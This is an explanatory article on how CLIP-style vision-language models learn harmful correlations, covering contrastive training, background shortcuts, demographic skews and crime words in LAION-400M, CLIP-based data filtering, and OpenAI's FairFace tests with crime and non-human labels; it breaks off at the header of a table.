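# Harmful correlations in CLIP and similar vision-language models: people, objects, backgrounds and logos

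## How CLIP labels an image, and when a learned correlation does harm

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is an image-recognition model that OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It learned from about 400 million pictures with text from the web, and it labels a new picture by finding which of several short texts matches it best. The user can write those texts after training, so one model can sort birds, cars or faces without being retrained. Other groups have trained open models in the same way on other data, and these are now also called CLIP models. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tests 194 publicly available vision-language models and lists image search, content moderation, recommendation and text-to-image generation among their uses.

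A model trained on web pictures learns which things tend to appear together, such as polar bears with snow or business suits with men. A learned correlation is harmful when relying on it insults, misrepresents or disadvantages people, or causes errors that matter in practice. By 2024 researchers had documented several harmful correlations in CLIP, including labels for members of the US Congress that followed gender stereotypes. In *SLANT*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2024) cited those findings and asked whether CLIP had also learned harmful correlations involving logos, which are common in web images.

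### Two encoders and a contrastive loss

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. The similarity of a picture and a text is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

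Training brings the vectors of matching pictures and captions together. The training program draws a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs, encodes all of them and computes the similarity of every image with every caption, which gives a table of $N \times N$ numbers. The true pairs lie on the diagonal. The program then adjusts both encoders so that the numbers on the diagonal rise relative to the others. This is contrastive training, and a model that learns this way from images and text is a contrastive vision-language model. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write out the quantity that the standard version minimises:

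$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of image $i$ and $y_i$ the vector of its caption, both scaled to length 1, so $x_i\cdot y_i$ is their cosine similarity. The number $t$ is a learned scale factor, which OpenAI capped at 100. The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption, given image $i$ and all $N$ captions. The second is the probability of the right image, given caption $i$ and all $N$ images. Both would be $1/N$ for an untrained model that gave every option equal probability. As they approach 1, their logarithms approach zero, and so does the loss.

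The formula treats every other caption in the batch as wrong for image $i$. Zhai and colleagues call this assumption noisy and imperfect, since one batch can easily contain two pictures of similar dogs. Their experiments showed little or no gain from batches larger than about 32,000 pairs. The formula also has no term for which part of the image produces the match, so anything in a picture, including the scenery, lowers the loss if it helps to distinguish the picture's caption from 32,000 others.

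The same paper introduces SigLIP, a variant that replaces the two fractions with a separate yes-or-no decision for each pair about whether the image and caption belong together. Training then takes fewer computing resources, but a SigLIP model can still label images the same way CLIP does.

### Choosing a label

To classify a picture, the user writes a list of candidate labels and puts each into a template such as "a photo of a dog". The text encoder turns each of these into a vector, the image encoder does the same for the picture, and the label with the highest cosine similarity wins. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the model has had no training examples for the task. For users who want probabilities as well, CLIP multiplies each similarity $s_c$ by its scale factor and converts the results:

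$$p_c=\frac{e^{100\,s_c}}{\sum_k e^{100\,s_k}}$$

In this invented example, a photograph shows a dog on a lawn, and the candidate texts are "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a wolf". The image's similarity is 0.25 to the dog text and 0.24 to the wolf text. Multiplied by 100, the similarities differ by 1, so the dog gets a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, and the wolf about 27%. Now suppose that the same dog, looking exactly as before, stands in snow, and that the snow lowers the dog's similarity by 0.01 and raises the wolf's by 0.01. The wolf now leads by 0.01, so it gets about 73% and the dog about 27%.

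The scale factor affects only how confident the answer appears. The label depends on which similarity is highest, so the snow would have changed it at any scale. The probabilities also depend on the list of candidates. If the user adds a third text that also scores 0.25 for the dog on the lawn, the probability of "dog" drops from 73% to 42%, although the picture's similarity to "dog" hasn't changed. CLIP always picks a label from the list, so it can't answer "none of these" unless the user includes that option. If the list contains "thief", CLIP can therefore return "thief" for a photograph of anybody. Sarridis and colleagues add that zero-shot use involves no further training in which someone might correct a bias, so any bias the model has learned reaches the user directly.

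### Shortcuts, groups and worst-group accuracy

A cue is any part or property of an image that moves the model's prediction, such as the shape of an ear or the snow on the ground. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but does not make the label true, such as a link between snow and the label "wolf". Statisticians use the term for any correlation that is not causal, but machine-learning researchers seldom apply that test. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers and found 12 that relied on a causal definition. In 126 papers the complaint was that the link fails on new data, in 104 that the cue is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that the link does harm, and in 53 that a human would not use it (some papers are counted more than once). A correlation can have one of these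 problems but not another.

A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts by their results, as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Its simplest demonstration is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by position rather than shape. More test pictures with the original layout could not have revealed this, since rules based on shape and position give the same answers there. Similarly, a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around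 them will seem accurate until it is tested on cows in other places, such as on a beach.

Researchers therefore need conflicting images, in which the cue points to the wrong label, and they need to score them separately. To do this, they divide the test images into groups, each containing the images that share one label and one value of the cue. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by combining photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

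Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_{g}\;\frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

$D_g$ is the set of test images in group $g$, $f(x)$ is the label the model gives image $x$, and $y$ is the true label. The bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary image classifier (not a CLIP model) that reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in its worst group. The figures were 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise hair colour and the cue was gender. These failures barely affect the average because the groups are small. If a group makes up 1.2% of the images, a model can mislabel 40% of that group and lower its average accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

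Each additional cue multiplies the number of groups. In UrbanCars, one of the benchmarks Sarridis and colleagues used, the car, the background and an object beside the car can each be urban or rural, which makes eight groups. When a pickup truck, which counts as rural, is on a city street next to a traffic light, both the background and the object conflict with the car's label.

A low score in one group shows where a model fails but not why. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) traced which regions of animal photographs most influenced CLIP's answers. In one case, CLIP mistook a jaguar for a cheetah although the influential region was the animal itself. In another, it correctly named a water ouzel, a small bird that feeds in streams, largely because of the surrounding water. Accuracy alone therefore does not show whether CLIP relied on the background. Composed datasets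 such as Waterbirds and UrbanCars make this easier to tell because researchers choose which background goes with which object, but the pictures are artificial.

### Three kinds of correlation

The grass behind a bear, the link between men and the word "executive", and the label "thief" for a face need different measurements, though writers on bias in CLIP often discuss them together.

**Grass behind a bear.** The background of a photograph doesn't determine which animal is in it, but it can affect whether CLIP recognises the animal. For *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected wildlife photographs and sorted them by background. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, recognised 97.62% of the polar bears on snow but 70.91% of those on grass. This gap is larger than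 is typical, because Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds on which this same model did best and worst. Each photograph has a correct label that a zoologist could confirm, so the fault can be measured by comparing accuracy across backgrounds. The error insults nobody, but it would matter to someone using the model to count bears.

**Men and "executive".** This correlation reflects real frequencies. Bell and Wang point out that most chief executives of S&P 500 companies are men and most nurses worldwide are women. Web pictures show the same imbalance. The correlation will often hold on new data, and a model that uses a person's apparent gender to decide between "executive" and "nurse" may score higher on a test set with that imbalance.

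Measuring accuracy by group still catches part of the problem. If a model tags female doctors as nurses, its accuracy falls for women. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes this error in image-tagging systems. But it also describes systems that tend to tag men with their profession and women with their appearance. Even if each tag is correct, together they suggest that men matter for their work and women for their looks. Katzman and colleagues call this a representational harm, meaning it affects the standing of a social group, as opposed to an allocational harm, which deprives the group's members of a job, a loan or another opportunity.

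To find such a pattern, researchers have to compare how often a model gives each label to men and to women. OpenAI's paper on CLIP made this comparison with photographs of members of Congress, and CLIP gave the label "executive" to the men more often. They all held the same kind of office, so the difference is hard to attribute to their jobs.

Whether a link like this counts as a fault depends partly on what the model is for. Bell and Wang describe a choice between representing the world as it is and as it might become. A correlation can also involve gender without being harmful in this sense. In CelebA, 95% of the people with blond hair are women. A model that relies on this will make mistakes about blond men, but Bell and Wang think the correlation is unlikely to do much harm to how anyone is represented.

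A portrait contains no evidence of theft, so "thief" is never the right label for a face based on the picture alone. This means there are no correct cases on which to compute accuracy for that label. If the user includes "thief" among the possible labels and the model chooses it, an overall accuracy score counts the error but gives it the same weight as a mistake about the person's age.

Researchers can count how often the label occurs. Katzman and colleagues say this approach assumes that certain tags, or certain pairings of tag and image, are wrong in themselves. Their best-known example is the tag "gorillas" that Google Photos applied to a picture of Black people, where neither the word nor the picture would have been objectionable alone. However, someone has to list the offensive pairings in advance, and no list will be complete. A count also doesn't show who receives the label, so researchers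 need to compare rates between groups of people as well. They still need the count, because a model that labeled a tenth of the people of every race and gender as thieves would show no gap between groups, but the labels would still be insulting.

These pairings of problem and measurement are not strict. Measuring accuracy can also help with degrading labels, for example if a system applies the tag "human" more reliably to white people than to others. Katzman and colleagues conclude that "no single measurement approach is definitive". OpenAI's paper argues that even a model with higher accuracy and smaller gaps between groups may have more unequal effects in use, because a company can cite the good scores to justify face recognition and then deploy it mainly against some of those groups.

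## How correlations pass from web captions into the model

Much of the web text that CLIP models learn from is alt text, the description that a browser shows or a screen reader reads aloud in place of an image. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) point out in *Who's in and who's out?* that many site owners write alt text to attract search engines, and that about one description in nine on the home pages of popular websites is an uninformative word such as "blank". OpenAI has not released the image-text pairs that it trained its own CLIP model on, so researchers who want to compare a model with its training data use public datasets such as LAION-400M.

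### People and crime words in LAION-400M

Earlier studies of LAION-400M covered only parts of it, or only its text. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in all of the about 376 million pictures they could still download. A detection program first drew a box around each person it found. When a human checked 200 pictures, the boxes were right in 82.5%, 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5% lacked a box for someone. The team then dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels did not reliably match human ones below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures.

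Three multimodal language models (which take images as input) labelled the gender of people in 3 million of the boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The team selected 100,000 boxes, almost all with labels on which the three models agreed, and used them to fine-tune a SigLIP model that then labelled the whole dataset. It matched the agreed label for 97.2% of the boxes held back for testing. A second classifier, built in a similar way, assigned one of seven race or ethnicity categories or "unclear", and matched 87.4% of its test labels. Both classifiers label people by appearance, which may differ from how they identify.

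Those percentages measure agreement with other models. For a comparison with people, two annotators labelled 648 images, and the team computed Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For race, it averaged 0.638 between the humans and the classifier and 0.654 between the two humans. The classifier therefore agreed with the humans about as well as they agreed with each other, but people often disagree about race from a photograph. White, Latino and Middle Eastern were among the categories people confused most. For gender, the classifier never labelled someone male whom the humans labelled female, or the reverse, although it sometimes guessed from clothing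 where the humans chose "unclear".

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. About 28% show White people, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes have no clear race label. Only 17% of the images show both men and women. Since alt text describes a whole picture, a picture containing only men links every word of its caption to men, including words that have nothing to do with gender.

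Girrbach and colleagues then retrieved all images whose captions contain any of 63 crime-related words. For each group $g$ they computed how far its share of these images departs from its share of the dataset:

$$\Delta_g=\frac{\text{share of } g \text{ among images with crime words}}{\text{share of } g \text{ in the whole dataset}}-1$$

If a group made up 2% of the dataset and 3% of the images with crime words, its $\Delta$ would be +50%. The result for men was +57%. By race, the largest increase was +206% for people perceived as Middle Eastern, about three times their base share. The increase was 51% for Black people and 13% to 20% for Southeast Asian, Latino and South Asian people. White and East Asian people both appeared 22% less often than expected. Among non-neutral captions, 40% of those for Middle Eastern people were negative, compared with 33% for men and 21% for women.

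A word search doesn't show whether the person in a picture is a suspect, a victim, a police officer or an actor in a crime series, so these figures don't measure how often captions describe someone as a suspect. The difference may have little effect on the model, because the contrastive loss raises the similarity between a picture and its caption whatever role the person plays.

### From the captions to CLIP's similarities

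An imbalance in the captions doesn't prove that CLIP learned it. To test whether CLIP learned gender imbalances, Girrbach and colleagues took 2,261 words for social roles and occupations, such as "sailor" and "client", that each appear at least 100 times in LAION-400M. For each word, they found the captions that contain it and kept those whose pictures show only women or only men. They measured bias in the data as the percentage of these pictures that show women.

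Their measure of bias in the model uses cosine similarities. Let $F$ be a set of pictures of women and $M$ a set of pictures of men. For a word $c$, let $m_F$ and $m_M$ be its average similarity to the pictures in each set, and $\sigma_c$ the standard deviation of its similarities to all of the pictures together:

$$d(c)=\frac{m_F-m_M}{\sigma_c}$$

The numerator is positive if the word is closer to pictures of women and negative if closer to pictures of men. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all words on the same scale. Suppose "sailor" has an average similarity of 0.20 to the pictures of women and 0.22 to the pictures of men, and the similarities have a standard deviation of 0.02. Then $d$ is −1, so the two averages are one standard deviation apart.

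The team plotted $d(c)$ against the percentage of women for every word and fitted a straight line. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in $d$ that the line accounts for. It was 0.57 when $F$ and $M$ were synthetic faces from CausalFaces, 0.64 with photographs from the Phase dataset, and 0.71 with pictures from LAION-400M itself. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. The team also tested two versions of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that learned from similar web data, by counting how many of the generated people were women. $R^2$ was 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other.

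Girrbach and colleagues summarise this as 60–70% of the gender bias in these models. The figure is a share of the differences *between words*, so it measures how well the captions predict which words the model associates more with women and which more with men. It doesn't measure whether CLIP exaggerates these associations. If the model doubled every difference in the data, the points would still lie on a straight line and $R^2$ would be 1. Curved fits raised $R^2$ by only one to three points, so most of the unexplained part must have some other source. One candidate is indirect association, in which a word picks up a gender association from other words that often appear in the same captions.

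The fit also does not show cause. If words that appear with women also appear with particular clothes or settings, CLIP could have learned from those instead, and the count of women would still predict the result. The gender labels come from a SigLIP model, a close relative of CLIP that sometimes relies on clothing, so the measurements of the data and of the model could share some errors. The highest $R^2$ also comes from pictures in the same collection that CLIP was trained on.

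Retraining the model on altered data would be a stronger test. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this for a different question in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, and their result shows that correlations of this sort can mislead. CLIP recognised 35% of sketches that had no close match in LAION-400M and up to 69% of those with near-copies, which suggested that near-copies explained its success on sketches. The team then removed every training image that was closer to a test sketch than anything in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. CLIP models trained on the remaining data did only slightly worse. Accuracy did fall sharply when the team removed far more images, starting with the most similar. Similarity therefore had some effect, but CLIP's success depended much less on near-copies than the correlation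 implied. Such experiments take a lot of computation, since each model needs several days of training on eight GPUs.

The transfer test was inconclusive for race because too few captions combine the tested words with people who aren't White. LAION-400M links Black and Middle Eastern people to crime words disproportionately often, and CLIP probably learned something from that, but gender is the only attribute for which Girrbach and colleagues could show that correlations pass from the captions into the model.

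### Why contrastive training can learn the background

Captions often omit the background. *SAGE* (2025) gives the example of "a photo of a landbird". If most pictures with this caption show land, CLIP may match the text to the land instead of the bird's features. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the caption's vector, $\mathbf{v}$ the picture's vector and $\mathbf{u}_s$ the unmentioned "land background". *SAGE* defines a model as having a multimodal spurious bias when $p(\mathbf{u}_s\mid\mathbf{u})\approx 1$ and $p(\mathbf{u}_s\mid\mathbf{v})\approx 1$, which means that the caption or the picture alone makes land almost certain.

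Wang and colleagues proved that contrastive training leads to errors of this kind under certain conditions. Their model world has two labels, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, which could stand for landbirds and waterbirds. Two numbers describe each picture and its caption:

- $z_{inv}$ describes the animal. It follows a normal distribution with mean $y$ and variance $\sigma_{inv}^2$.
- $z_{spu}$ describes the background. It follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_{spu}\,a$ and variance $\sigma_{spu}^2$, where $a$ is 1 for land and −1 for water.

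In the training data, the background $a$ matches the label $y$ with probability $p_{spu}$. Both encoders are linear, and a simplified linear loss replaces CLIP's loss.

The theorem needs four assumptions. The correlation $p_{spu}$ is close to 1. Animals vary more in appearance than backgrounds do ($\sigma_{inv}>\sigma_{spu}$). The inputs have at least on the order of as many dimensions as there are training examples. Lastly, the background is strong, which Wang and colleagues interpret as filling a relatively large part of the picture:

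$$\mu_{spu}\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma_{inv}^2+2}{2}$$

The animal's own mean has size 1, so this condition requires the background to give a stronger signal than the animal. Under these assumptions, and apart from terms that vanish as the dataset grows, the model's error on conflicting images is at least $1-\Phi(\kappa_1)$, and its accuracy on images where the background agrees with the label is at least $1-\Phi(\kappa_2)$, where

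$$\kappa_1=\frac{q-r}{\sqrt{q^2\sigma_{inv}^2+r^2\sigma_{spu}^2}}$$

$$\kappa_2=\frac{-(q+r)}{\sqrt{q^2\sigma_{inv}^2+r^2\sigma_{spu}^2}}$$

Here $q$ stands for $1+\sigma_{inv}^2$ and $r$ for $2\mu_{spu}p_{spu}-1$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

With $\sigma_{inv}^2=1$, $\mu_{spu}=2$, $\sigma_{spu}=0.5$ and $p_{spu}$ practically equal to 1, the fourth assumption holds, since 2 is more than 1.5. Then $q=2$, $r=3$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{4+9\times 0.25}=2.5$, so $\kappa_1=-1/2.5=-0.4$ and $\kappa_2=-5/2.5=-2$. The model is therefore wrong on at least about 66% of the conflicting images, such as a landbird over water, while random guessing would be wrong on 50%. It is right on at least about 98% of the other images.

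This happens because of how the trained model computes similarity. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) shows that in this setting, similarity is approximately a sum of products. Each feature of the picture is multiplied by each feature of the text and by a weight that reflects how strongly the two went together in the training data. The text "a photo of a landbird" specifies no background, so its background feature is zero. But land in the picture still raises its similarity to this text, because land in pictures and landbirds in captions went together in the training data.

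In the example, the weight between the animal in the picture and the animal in the text is $1+\sigma_{inv}^2=2$, and the weight between the background in the picture and the animal in the text is also 2. For a landbird over water, the animal adds $2\times 1=2$ to the similarity with "landbird" on average, and the water subtracts $2\times 2=4$, so the background outweighs the animal. The error computed directly from these weights is about 81%, so the theorem's 66% is a cautious lower bound. With these numbers, the background outweighs the animal on average whenever the two agree in more than 75% of the training pictures, so the correlation needn't be perfect.

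### A test with coloured backgrounds

A proof about linear encoders and two features may not carry over to real networks, so Wang and colleagues built ColoredCOCO, which contains nine kinds of object on coloured backgrounds. In the training set, 80% of the images of each kind had the background colour assigned to that kind, and the rest had random colours. In the conflicting test images, each object appeared on a colour assigned to another kind. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP models on the training images in three ways. Two used the contrastive loss, one with captions that named only the object and the other with captions that also named the background colour. The third was ordinary supervised training, which uses labels instead of captions.

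| Image encoder | Fine-tuning | Accuracy, colours as in training (%) | Accuracy, conflicting colours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 69.67 | 68.33 |
| ResNet-50 | contrastive, object named | 95.67 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-50 | contrastive, object and colour named | 94.11 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-50 | supervised | 94.44 | 5.33 |
| ViT-B/16 | none | 73.11 | 71.22 |
| ViT-B/16 | contrastive, object named | 97.89 | 21.00 |
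| ViT-B/16 | contrastive, object and colour named | 97.11 | 1.67 |
| ViT-B/16 | supervised | 94.78 | 1.33 |

Before fine-tuning, the colours made almost no difference. Afterwards, most of the models were nearly always wrong on conflicting images. Random guessing among nine labels would be right 11% of the time, so a model that scored below 1% was naming the object that usually went with the colour.

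Wang and colleagues conclude that the contrastive loss gives no real protection compared with supervised training. Three of the four comparisons fit this conclusion, but the ViT-B/16 model with captions naming only the object got 21% of the conflicting images right, against 1.33% for its supervised counterpart. That is still very poor, but the difference is large. The team chose its training settings by accuracy on images with the usual colours, which may have favoured models that relied on colour.

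Another possible explanation was that CLIP's text encoder had encoded the captions inaccurately. The researchers tested this with coloured digits and an artificial text encoding that represented every digit and colour perfectly. Contrastive and supervised training again performed similarly.

### When contrastive training does better

Xue and colleagues start from the same two features and reach a more favourable conclusion. They assume the background signal is only as strong as the animal's, so $\mu_{spu}=1$. With $\sigma_{inv}=1$ and an almost perfect correlation, a conflicting background now subtracts 1 on average while the animal adds 2, so the prediction usually follows the animal. The contrastive model gets 69% of conflicting images right, while a supervised model gets at most a third. On images whose backgrounds are unrelated to their labels, the contrastive model reaches at least 81%,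 close to the best possible accuracy of 85%.

The two theorems are compatible because they describe the same formula on opposite sides of the point where the background begins to outweigh the animal. Neither theorem shows which side real photographs fall on.

Xue and colleagues identify two reasons why contrastive training can help. One is that it compares examples of the same kind. A batch may contain many cows on grass, and to match each picture with its own caption, the model has to learn how the cows differ. Grass looks much the same in every picture, so it helps little with the matching. A supervised model only has to output "cow" for all of them, which it can easily do by detecting grass.

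The other comes from captions of pictures whose main subject is something else. Suppose every picture labelled "tree" has green leaves, but some pictures of wolves also show bare trees, and their captions mention them. A contrastive model can learn from those captions that trees aren't always green. A supervised model receives only the label "wolf" for these pictures and tends to overlook the trees.

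Both depend on what the captions describe. If captions include the word "cow" but don't describe the particular cow, the formula's 69% drops to 50%, which is chance. Describing variations in the background makes no appreciable difference, because the link between background and label remains. This agrees with ColoredCOCO, where naming the colour didn't help. ColoredCOCO was also a hard case for contrastive training, because its captions were fixed templates that described nothing individual about the object. Web alt text is more varied, but much of it is short or uninformative, so CLIP probably gets less of this benefit than the theory allows.

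Small experiments on real pictures by Xue and colleagues support the role of captions. They trained a three-layer network on top of frozen encoders, using two captioned datasets, and tested it on six altered versions of ImageNet. Replacing the captions with bare labels made the models less robust. The contrastive models scored higher on the altered images than would be expected of supervised models with the same accuracy on ordinary images. But the contrastive models were less accurate on ordinary images, so the two types scored about the same on the altered ones.

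Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) had earlier compared five possible explanations for CLIP's robustness in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. According to Xue and colleagues, that paper attributes the gains to large and diverse training images, with little contribution from the loss or the text. Xue and colleagues disagree, because in their theory the loss and the captions contribute too. In both accounts the choice of training pairs matters, and developers of many open models have used CLIP itself to help choose them.

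### CLIP as a filter for the next dataset

Much of the text on the web doesn't describe the picture next to it. To remove such pairs, LAION-400M used OpenAI's CLIP to compare each picture with its text and kept only pairs with a cosine similarity of at least about 0.3. DataComp, a later and larger collection, kept the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity. Other groups then trained new CLIP models on the remaining pairs.

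A pair scores highly if OpenAI's CLIP already associates that kind of picture with that kind of text. If CLIP links men with technology, a caption about technology is more likely to pass with a picture of a man than with a picture of a woman, so the next model trains on data in which the link is stronger.

Hong and colleagues applied DataComp's filter to 12.8 million unfiltered pairs, and it kept 3.84 million. Among texts mentioning an identity, the filter kept a much smaller percentage of those with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" than of the others. It kept texts containing "technology", "career" or "person" more often if they also contained words for men, and texts containing "queen" or "girl" more often if they also contained words for women.

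The team ran Amazon's face-analysis software on a sample of 100,000 pictures and kept the roughly 11,000 that showed exactly one face. About 29% of the faces that the software classed as male passed the filter, compared with about 25% of those classed as female, a difference of 3.8 percentage points. As a result, the sample went from having 42.1% more male than female faces before filtering to 63.9% more afterwards. Below age 20, female faces outnumbered male faces and passed more often, while above 20 the reverse was true.

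Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because the filter removes a larger share of the groups that were already less common. English texts had a pass rate of 48%, which implies that filtering also raised their share of the texts from 35.5% to about 57%. That is unsurprising for a model trained on English captions, but websites from non-Western countries also had lower pass rates, and the team found some of this difference even among English texts.

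Race fits the pattern less well. The team grouped the faces by their similarity to portraits of people who had stated their own race. Two thirds of the faces fell into the White group, but the Black group had the highest pass rate, followed by the Latino, White and Asian groups.

Pass rates could differ between groups even if CLIP doesn't react to a person's gender or race, because some groups may appear more often on websites with careful alt text, which would pass any reasonable filter. The audit also didn't train models on filtered and unfiltered pairs to compare their biases. For LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues counted crime words only in pairs that had already passed filtering with OpenAI's CLIP, so their figures don't show how much of the pattern was already on the web and how much came from the filter.

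## Crime, animal and stereotype labels given to people

The 2021 paper in which OpenAI introduced CLIP also reported the first results on degrading labels. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) describes the same tests and how the choice of labels affects the results.

### OpenAI's test with FairFace

FairFace is a collection of face photographs from Flickr, roughly balanced across seven race categories and labelled by race, gender and age. OpenAI's researchers had CLIP classify 10,000 of these faces using 21 labels. Fourteen labels combined a race category with a gender. Four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three were related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

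CLIP gave 4.9% of the faces a non-human label. For Black people the figure was about 14%, with a confidence interval from 12.6% to 16.4%, and for every other group it was below 8%. Crime labels went to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women. Each image received only one label, so the two percentages for each race can be added:

| Race category in FairFace | Crime label (%) | Non-human label (%) | Either (%) |
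|---|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 | 30.4 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 | 32.0 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 | 21.7 |
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 | 30.8 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 | 14.5 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

CLIP gave crime labels most often to White and Indian faces, and Black faces ranked fourth. Later summaries often omit this detail. For example, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) write in *Data Matters Most* that CLIP misclassified Black faces as "gorilla" or "thief". Both errors occurred, but only the animal labels went mainly to Black faces.

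When OpenAI tested CLIP only on classifying a person's gender, CLIP was right more than 95% of the time in every race category, so these mistakes were not due to an inability to recognize facial features.

### What happened when the list included "child"

People under 20 received crime labels in about 18% of cases and non-human labels in about 14%, more than any other age group. The list's 14 ordinary labels described only men and women, so OpenAI's researchers added the label "child" and repeated the test. The share of children aged 3 to 9 given a crime or non-human label fell from 35.0% to 4.3%, and the share of those aged 10 to 19 fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. The share fell by 1.3 percentage points or less in every age group from 20 upwards.

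The extra label changed none of CLIP's existing similarities. Let $B$ be the set of degrading labels, $H$ the set of all other labels, and $s_c$ the similarity between the image and label $c$. CLIP returns a degrading label when

$$\max_{b\in B}s_b>\max_{h\in H}s_h$$

Adding "child" to $H$ leaves the left side unchanged and can raise the right side but not lower it. Suppose a photograph of a girl has a similarity of 0.22 to "suspicious person" and at most 0.21 to any of the labels for men and women. CLIP then labels her a suspicious person. If her similarity to "child" is 0.26, adding that label makes CLIP label her a child instead.

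An error rate from such a test therefore depends on both the model and the list of labels. Adding harmless labels can only lower the rate, and adding degrading ones can only raise it, so studies with different lists can't be compared directly. The list can even change which groups are most affected. With the original list, children aged 3 to 9 had the highest rate of any age group, at 35.0% compared with 19.1% for people in their fifties. After "child" was added, their rate was 4.3%, compared with 18.6% for people in their fifties. A tester who had included "child" from the start would have missed the problem, even though it would still affect any developer who left that label out.

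Agarwal and colleagues accept this limitation. They write that the results can change with the categories and the words used to describe them, and that they meant the experiments to prompt further research.

### Why the race figures may differ from the caption counts

Girrbach and colleagues found that crime words in LAION-400M appeared with pictures of Middle Eastern and Black people more often than expected, and with pictures of White people less often than expected. A model that reproduced those frequencies would give White faces fewer crime labels than Black faces, but OpenAI's CLIP gave White faces more. OpenAI's researchers did not explain why the groups ranked in this order, so any explanation is a hypothesis.

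One is that the training data differ, since crime words may have been distributed differently in OpenAI's unreleased data.

Another possible explanation is that the degrading labels were mutually exclusive. An image that CLIP labelled "gorilla" could not also be labelled "thief", which would lower the crime figure for Black people in particular. This could explain at most part of the difference. Among images without an animal label, 19% of those of Black people got a crime label, compared with 26% of those of White people. Even if every image with an animal label had otherwise got a crime label, the rates for the two groups would only have been equal, at about 30%.

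The race labels may matter more. Caption writers may seldom mention that someone is White. If so, a label for White men would match their faces only loosely, and "criminal" could more easily score higher. *Uncovering Bias in Foundation Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. The researchers added labels such as "criminal" and "hero" to lists of ordinary labels, and found that CLIP recognised White people in FairFace comparatively poorly. But this explanation doesn't obviously cover Indian faces, which had almost the same rate of crime labels.

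If the race labels do compete unequally, a group can get fewer crime labels and still be more closely associated with crime. In an invented example, a White man's face has a similarity of 0.24 to "thief" and 0.23 to "White man", while a Black man's face has a similarity of 0.25 to "thief" and 0.27 to "Black man". CLIP gives each face the label with the highest similarity, so it labels the White man "thief" and the Black man "Black man". But in a search for "thief", the Black man comes first, because the search ranks the pictures only by their similarity to that word.

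Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, tested CLIP by searching. They compiled 374 words for occupations, behaviour, crime and other subjects, put each into a short caption, and retrieved the 100 FairFace faces with the highest similarity to it. A search for "terrorist" returned mostly Middle Eastern men. The team also calculated how much closer each word was to one group than to everyone else, in standard deviations. For an open CLIP model trained on about two billion LAION pairs, these were the crime words most closely associated with four of the groups:

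| Group | Crime word | Difference from everyone else (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
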